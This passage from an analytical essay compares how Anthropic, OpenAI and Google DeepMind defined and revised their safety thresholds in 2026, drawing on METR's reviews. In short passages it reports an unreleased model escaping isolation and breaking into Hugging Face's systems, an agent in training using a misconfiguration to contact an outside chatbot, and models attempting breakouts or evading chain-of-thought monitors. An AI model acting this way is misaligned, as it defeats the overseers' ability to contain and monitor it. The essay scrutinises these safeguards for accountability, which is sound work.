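The same model was therefore close to the old threshold and far from the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, said that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks but was still far from automating all of the company's AI research. In the terms of the invented policy, this is a raised bar, and its timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious.

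Version 3.0 still kept most of what the entry-level threshold had required, but under a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. Anthropic promised to describe that risk in regular reports. It also acknowledged that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with less demanding duties attached. The July version still contains that suggestion, but no such threshold.

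### Why a doubled rate means 81-fold

The April version spells out the arithmetic. Suppose that each year AI developers use three times as much computing and improve their methods enough to get three times as much out of it. These gains multiply, so effective computing grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold increase.

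Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses these numbers and notes that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress. In the same example, if researchers became twice as productive and made two years of improvements to methods in one year, methods would improve 9-fold. Computing would still grow only 3-fold, because better AI research doesn't build chip factories. The total would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach the 81-fold gain of two ordinary years, researchers would have to make three years of improvements to methods in one.

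The April clarification rules out an argument that the February wording allowed. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Opus 4.6, their median estimate was that the model had doubled productivity. Such estimates are unreliable, but anyone who had read the February wording as being about productivity could have argued that Anthropic had already reached the threshold.

The April version also replaced February's fixed standard, the actual pace of 2018 to 2024, with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This helps exclude a doubling that Anthropic achieved by hiring more people and buying more chips, but nobody can observe the expected rate. Anthropic described the edit as mostly a clarification, but its changelog also mentions "some substantive changes".

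### When AI only keeps progress steady

The April comparison becomes a problem if progress without AI slows down. Suppose AI developers run short of chips and new ideas, and progress would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI. With AI's help, it stays at 9-fold. Two years at 3-fold would give the same 9-fold progress, so AI has doubled the rate. This crosses the threshold under the April wording but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than it was before AI contributed much.

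The table applies the three 2026 wordings to this case and three others. It covers only the rates and assumes that the past rate without AI was always 9-fold.

| Rate this year without AI | Actual rate this year | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
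| 27-fold, after heavy spending on chips | 81-fold | Unclear | Not crossed | Not crossed |

Anthropic defends the July wording by arguing that if other factors keep slowing progress and AI keeps making up the difference, the natural forecast is that progress will continue at a similar pace rather than accelerate. The company wrote that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is the feedback loop, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Another advantage of the July version, which the company did not mention, is that a reviewer can check at least half of the comparison, because past rates of progress are on record.

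The objection is that the threshold is also meant to address dangers other than a feedback loop. Anthropic's recommendations for developers who cross it include protecting models from theft by governments and from malicious insiders, and being suspicious of safety evidence that AI systems may have produced or manipulated. These dangers don't depend on whether overall progress is speeding up. In the steady case, half of each year's progress comes from AI systems, so the company already relies on them heavily. A thief would also get a model that doubles the rate of research, and the original owner's shortage of chips wouldn't make it less useful to them.

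The slowdown might also end. If chips became plentiful again and progress without AI returned to 9-fold, the same models could raise the actual rate to 81-fold. That would cross the threshold without any improvement in the models, and the company would have to put its safeguards in place after the acceleration had begun.

I think the objection is right about security and Anthropic is right about feedback loops, which suggests having two triggers. The April wording would work well for an earlier trigger with lighter duties, which Anthropic has said might be sensible.

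The July version also requires that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. In April, it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it.

### How the tests wore out

While the definition was changing, the tests were becoming less useful. The February risk report lists five kinds of evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark | The model solved 21.24 on average |
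| Internal research tasks, such as speeding up machine-learning code | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had done | 0.613, above the line of 0.6 |
| A survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
| Charts of how fast its models were improving | Roughly steady progress, with low confidence |

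The 0.6 line was a rule-out threshold, set by the judgement of the person who designed the tests. If a model scored below it, Anthropic was prepared to say that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out equivalence, but it didn't establish it either, because small projects with clear instructions are easier than a researcher's job. Most of the automated tests had reached their limits, so the company relied mainly on the survey.

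The evidence also didn't match the new definition well. The survey was about replacing an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold Anthropic had just removed, while the new threshold was about doubling the pace of progress. The survey was still relevant to full automation, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace every researcher. But a model might double the pace without completely replacing anybody, and only the charts were direct evidence about that.

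### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked the 16 participants whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. They said the model had "raw power" but lacked taste, could not manage week-long ambiguous tasks by itself, and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

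Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". The company contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

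The lowest option available was "below 50%", which is a larger problem than the missing answer. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, which would be alarming, they would have ticked the same box as if they had thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a number.

METR also criticised the survey's wording, which made it easy for staff to tell which answer the company expected. The title named the safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's earlier controlled trial of how AI affects software developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects on their own work.

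Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could only reduce the number of worrying answers. Some of the five may have misread the question, but so may some of the 11 who answered "unlikely". METR received only summaries of the conversations, but saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

### What METR accepted and what it didn't

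METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

Its most important criticism is of Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose what to investigate. A company working this way might easily be doubling its rate of progress.

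One limit of the review was that Anthropic could veto its publication, because METR was still piloting the process. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything. METR wrote one version of the review for the risk report as it stood and another that accounted for expected corrections. METR (2026) recommends the original version, which includes its objection to how Anthropic had counted the missing answer. That seems right, since readers should be able to see the errors that prompted the corrections.

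In April, Anthropic concluded that its next strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, did not cross the threshold either, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model", in a passage quoted in an online discussion started by andsoitis. The main evidence was now that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. That judgement may be well informed, but Anthropic admitted that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

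### A factor of 1.97

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, lists the new threshold for automated AI research first among the changes to the policy. By then the question was mainly about pace. The company had rated this risk "very low" in February and rated it "low" in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, found noticeably less conviction in the August report, now that the best task-based tests had saturated.

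One of the models covered was Model 2, an internal system that appeared stronger than anything Anthropic had released. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release it. That doesn't affect this threshold, because an unreleased model can still speed up Anthropic's research.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied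 a factor of 1.97.

"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but METR pointed out that "about two" would have told readers more. If the factor compares rates of progress, and the baseline is 9-fold progress in a year, a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold progress, while the threshold of two requires 81-fold. No existing measurement is precise enough to tell these apart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's separate estimate of how much faster capabilities were improving ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3. With the same baseline, that means anything from 17-fold to 729-fold progress in a year.

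With so much uncertainty, whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on the burden of proof. Under the March 2025 version, Anthropic could keep a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which would be hard to say of a model associated with a factor of 1.97. Since April 2026, the threshold has been met only "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so it isn't met while the company is unsure. This change matters at least as much as the changes in what Anthropic compares progress with, and it is much less conspicuous.

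In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

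The baseline is also uncertain. Under the July wording, Anthropic has to identify the fastest progress it made without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Its progress sped up in 2025, and in August it was fairly confident that this was due to factors other than AI. If so, the faster pace may belong in the baseline. If including it raised the baseline from 9-fold to 27-fold, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 729-fold. A judgement about what caused one past speed-up could therefore matter far more than the difference between 1.97 and two.

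Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is legitimate for this threshold, since evidence about how a company doubled its pace could help a competitor do the same. But the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

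### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the statement, which appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Anthropic based it on the overall pace of its progress and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this uncertain.

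These two statements are compatible because, since April, the definition has covered a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect", so an expected doubling is enough. Including expected doublings is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for a clear trend would act too late. Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until after it happened.

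The drawback is that the test is now partly a forecast, and somebody who wanted to dispute the decision would have few details to challenge. Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not discuss.

A company that declares a threshold met usually takes on duties and bad publicity, which makes the declaration more credible. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock market listing. Investors might well be pleased to learn that a company expects AI to double its rate of progress. The decision may still have been right, and METR had found a similar acceleration a few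 days before. But the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been from a company that wasn't about to list.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels in its AI self-improvement category. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

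| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Replacing all researchers, or a faster pace of progress | Help for each researcher | A superhuman research scientist, or a faster pace of progress |
| Compared with what? | Progress without AI, both estimated and past | Researchers in 2024 | Progress in 2024 |
| How much? | Twice the rate | One good engineer per researcher | Five times the rate |
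| When can the company tell? | As soon as it expects the doubling | Once researchers get that much help | For the faster pace, after several months |

The High level is close to the reading that Anthropic rejected in April, because it is about how much individual researchers can do. A capable assistant for every researcher could plausibly double their output, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff estimated for Opus 4.6. But OpenAI did not express the level as a percentage, so two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a model had reached it.

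Critical is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. With a baseline of 9-fold progress a year, five times the rate would mean 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. A company whose rate of progress had just doubled would fall far short of that. If AI only keeps progress steady, a model might well reach High, but the pace of progress wouldn't qualify it for Critical.

Because OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2024, it doesn't have to decide which later years count as free of AI's influence, and a burst of progress in 2025 can't raise the standard. But the comparison will get harder over time, because fewer researchers will remember how long a task took them in 2024, and new recruits will never have done the job without AI.

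OpenAI's early threshold, a good assistant for each researcher, is of the kind that Anthropic removed in February 2026. OpenAI's next threshold is a fivefold acceleration, and Anthropic's only remaining threshold falls somewhere between these two. If both companies had the same model and the same doubled rate of progress, Anthropic would have reached its threshold for AI research, while OpenAI would still be well short of its highest one.

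## What happens when a company says a threshold has been crossed

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold, in another category, cybersecurity. It released Astra to the public two days later. Its framework called for halting further development of such a model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not changed the threshold's wording since April 2025, so this case is mostly about how the company responded to the crossing.

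### Meeting a threshold and failing to rule it out

A company can announce that a model meets a threshold, or only that it can't rule this out. Unlike the first statement, the second is partly about the company's tests. It can become true because the tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, even if the model has hardly improved.

A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a capability may have to apply safeguards when a company that waits for proof does not, as in the example of the invented company's score of 55%. Acting early may cost money and annoy users unnecessarily, but safeguards applied after an attack can't undo it. OpenAI acted early with Astra, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic's threshold for AI research now applies only if the company determines that a model has crossed it.

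### "Critical" in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI first defined Critical cybersecurity capability in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and revised the definition in April 2025. Both versions refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, and to hardened systems, which have extra protection against attack.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
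|---|---|---|
| What is the first way to reach Critical? | Developing zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects", without human help | Doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| What is the second way? | Devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | The same |
| May OpenAI develop the model further? | Only if safeguards bring its risk score down to High or below, though work that improves safety may continue | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
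| May OpenAI release it? | Only if safeguards bring the score down to Medium or below | Yes, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

The 2025 definition is easier to meet, because a model that can break all software can also break many hardened systems, but not the reverse. Nobody could test a model on all software, so evaluators could hardly have shown that a model met the first part of the 2023 definition. OpenAI lowered this threshold before any of its models had reached it.

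OpenAI also loosened the rules for releasing a Critical model in the same revision. In 2023 it planned to test each model with and without safeguards, and the score with safeguards decided whether it could release the model. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The 2025 version also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. A Medium score in cybersecurity had meant that a model could more than halve the time a human attacker needs for key tasks.

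A reasonable argument for this change is that, as OpenAI pointed out, reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability. A dangerous model behind good safeguards is still just as capable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new requirements as stronger. But an outsider could have compared a score of Medium with the published definition of Medium, and "sufficiently minimize" offers much less to check. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the loss of the lower levels regrettable because they had helped people think about how dangerous a model was.

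The framework also left the response to Critical models unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework for this in 2025 and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI evidently knew about the gap, since it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived.

### A dispute about the High level

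In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of skipping required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

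The framework partly supports each side. Its description of the risk mentions cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but its list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment without repeating that condition. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the original wording ambiguous. In the terms of the invented company policy, OpenAI's clarification added a condition on the day the company needed it.

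OpenAI also put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the threshold had been crossed. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it used proxies and expert judgement, and treated the lack of a demonstration as enough to conclude that the model didn't have the ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't show the ability was missing, because an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI would have had a much harder case to make if it had asked whether it could rule the ability out, as it later did with Astra's cyber capabilities.

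### From the August notice to the release

OpenAI's 2023 framework described a hypothetical case similar to Astra's. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards are in place. The real warning came much later in the process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night", from evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

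| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What it did with training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept many workloads paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No finding yet | Restarted the large run, having set new safety and security requirements |
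| 1 September | Meets Critical | Still held back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Meets Critical | Released Astra with additional safeguards |

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also dealing with a security breach. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, a different unreleased model had escaped its isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects this pause with the framework, which had committed the company to pausing development at Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the incident and gives its purpose as securing the company's training systems.

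The August notice had clearer effects. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. From the day of the notice, OpenAI also monitored all use of Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Even where work continued, this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

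The July incident also showed that a threshold can't prompt safeguards during development if the company misjudges the model or if a model below the threshold can already do serious harm. The model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had rated Sol High and had never classed any model before Astra as Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

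On 1 September OpenAI went from saying it "cannot rule out" that a threshold had been crossed to finding that one had. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

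These results are strong, but they cover only a few systems, and the definition requires "many". OpenAI could have used that word to delay calling the model Critical. It deserves some credit for not doing so, even though the label also advertises the model's power.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, five independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer, so OpenAI also used classifiers to detect misuse and at first gave only a small group access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Another system monitored Astra's actions and could stop it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these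 protections might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. In simulations of a difficult cyber test, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

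### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted the large training run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This probably did not breach the 2025 framework, which required additional safeguards rather than a halt for models only forecast to reach Critical. By the time OpenAI made its finding, it had specified safeguards it considered adequate.

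That reading is fair to OpenAI, but it reveals a weakness in the promise. A company that chooses when to make its finding can finish its safeguards first, so the halt never applies. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI timed its finding this way, and the company did act on the August warning, but outsiders had to rely on its word about when the evidence became sufficient. OpenAI also wrote the standard for Critical safeguards while preparing to release the first model that needed them, which is a poor time to decide how strict they should be.

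OpenAI kept its definition when a model reached it, and still required safeguards before release. But in 2025 it had removed the fixed limit on how much risk could remain after safeguards. Nobody can say whether Astra would have met the old limit of Medium, since OpenAI no longer gives models that score. The 2023 text counted restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so the old limit might not have prevented a release.

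### The announced rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main safety document. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the requirement.

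OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave more detail on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop research models from producing output. These rules depend on how OpenAI is using a model, so they apply even if nobody has noticed that it has become Critical. They add to the published safeguards but don't change the definition of Critical, which is apparently still the one OpenAI wrote in April 2025.

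In an earlier incident, OpenAI may have been too slow to follow its own rule for pausing work. In August it had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 20 September an AI agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, staff far exceeded the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

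The 2023 version of the framework assigned testing to a dedicated Preparedness team, but it is disputed whether that team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently, so rewriting one document won't necessarily change the rules in the other.

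### Claude Opus 4 and the narrower security standard

Anthropic had faced a similar decision 15 months before OpenAI's August notice. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stronger set of safeguards that it had never activated before. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included classifiers to detect dangerous weapons-related requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls.

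Anthropic had narrowed the security half of ASL-3 with its footnote change on insiders eight days before the release. The excluded insiders included employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply.

A company might reasonably leave this threat to a later safety level, because a trusted employee is much harder to stop than an outside criminal. But Anthropic became less cautious about who might steal Opus 4 while taking the more cautious view of what the model could do. It could have made the exclusion when it wrote the standard, and outsiders had good reason to be suspicious that it did so when it must have known a model was about to need the protections.

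### Chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic has since changed the threshold behind the Opus 4 decision, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their corresponding definitions. The table simplifies the wording.

| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Helping an expert develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training create a known one | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helping anyone at all create a known one, or automating the whole process |
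| OpenAI, 2025 | Helping a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat, compared with tools available in 2021 | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or automating the whole process |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The same, for weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Significantly helping groups such as expert teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did |
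| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat | Significantly helping an expert develop a new one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | None |

OpenAI's 2025 revision raised the threshold for Critical. In 2023, a model that let anyone create a known weapon was Critical, so OpenAI would have had to restrict its development. Under the 2025 wording, the same ability makes a model only High. The revision also made a useful addition to High by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the latest public chatbots, a series of small improvements might never count as meaningful help, even if together they made weapons much easier to build.

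OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of risks that need more research, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds likewise cover only chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's revision made its higher threshold broader in one way and narrower in another. The threshold now covers help for expert teams that don't work for a state, but it also requires a potential for damage far beyond past catastrophes. A model that sped up a state's existing programme without making its weapons more destructive could have met the 2025 wording but might not meet the 2026 wording. People who worry about different attackers could reasonably disagree about whether the revision made the policy stricter.

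### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic said in 2023 that it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safeguards they required. Its February 2026 policy ended that unilateral promise. The policy separated the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them alone.

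Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and it would be less able to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. Anthropic had hoped that its first policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had been slow to act. It also believed that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable states.

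The argument about rivals is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. Since then, it had learned that too few others were following its example. That is a good reason to reconsider a plan, but it means the original promise depended on a condition that readers of the policy didn't know about. OpenAI's framework at least stated in advance how a rival's behaviour could change its safeguards.

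Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that without clear thresholds for action, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's answer is to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safeguards, so outsiders can see how far its plans fall short of its recommendations.

This is more honest than leaving in place a promise that the company no longer expected to fulfil, but it makes pauses much harder to predict. The 2026 policy still mentions delaying development, but only if Anthropic believes it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under the old policy, an outsider could tell whether a pause was due if they knew a model's capabilities and the state of Anthropic's safeguards. Now they would also need to know whether Anthropic thinks it is ahead of its competitors.

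### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind introduced its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised them twice in 2025. In February it dropped a general level for autonomy and added the levels for instrumental reasoning. In September it added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. The two companies had access to similar technology, so this difference probably reflects their views about which harms a safety policy should cover.

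The definitions also moved from what a model can do towards the harm that would result. In 2024 one cyber level applied to models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. By September 2025 the cyber level applied to models that could help with serious attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is closer to what people worry about, but evaluators can't measure it just by watching a model attack a test network, because it also depends on victims' defences and attackers' other tools. A model could therefore start or stop meeting the definition without changing.

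In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind called its protocols a recommended approach and warned that some safeguards do much less good unless other developers adopt them too. Anthropic built its policy around a similar concern a year later, but it had a firmer promise to withdraw than Google DeepMind did.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that closer testing can start before a model reaches them. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That November it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the cyber threshold. It did not declare that any of the three had crossed a critical level. An alert lets the company start preparing safeguards before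 it has to decide whether a model has crossed the critical level. OpenAI had less than four weeks to prepare safeguards between its notice about Astra and the release.

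## How changing definitions affect forecasts

A company that wants its safeguards ready in time has to forecast when its models will reach a capability threshold. That forecast won't be stable if the definition of the threshold keeps changing.

Two analysts who expect the same progress can make different forecasts because they define a capability differently. Suppose both are forecasting when the invented company from earlier will have an "autonomous software engineer". Last year's model completed 35 of the 100 tasks, this year's completed 55, and both analysts expect a further 20 each year. If one defines the term as a system that completes 50 tasks and the other as one that completes 70, the first will say it already exists and the second will say it is about nine months away.

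If she then uses the model, finds it disappointing and decides that 70 was the right number after all, her forecast moves nine months later. It moves because she has learned more about what she wants from a software engineer, without learning anything about how fast AI is improving. A reader who sees only her two dates will probably think she has become more pessimistic about AI.

A forecast can also go wrong when both analysts agree on the meaning and stick to it. Suppose they bet on whether the company will publish a score of at least 70 within a year. The company switches to harder tasks, and its next model scores 60 on them, though it would have scored 75 on the old ones. The analyst who bet on 70 loses despite being right about how capable the model would be.

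### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

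This is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Two previous surveys found the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
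|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

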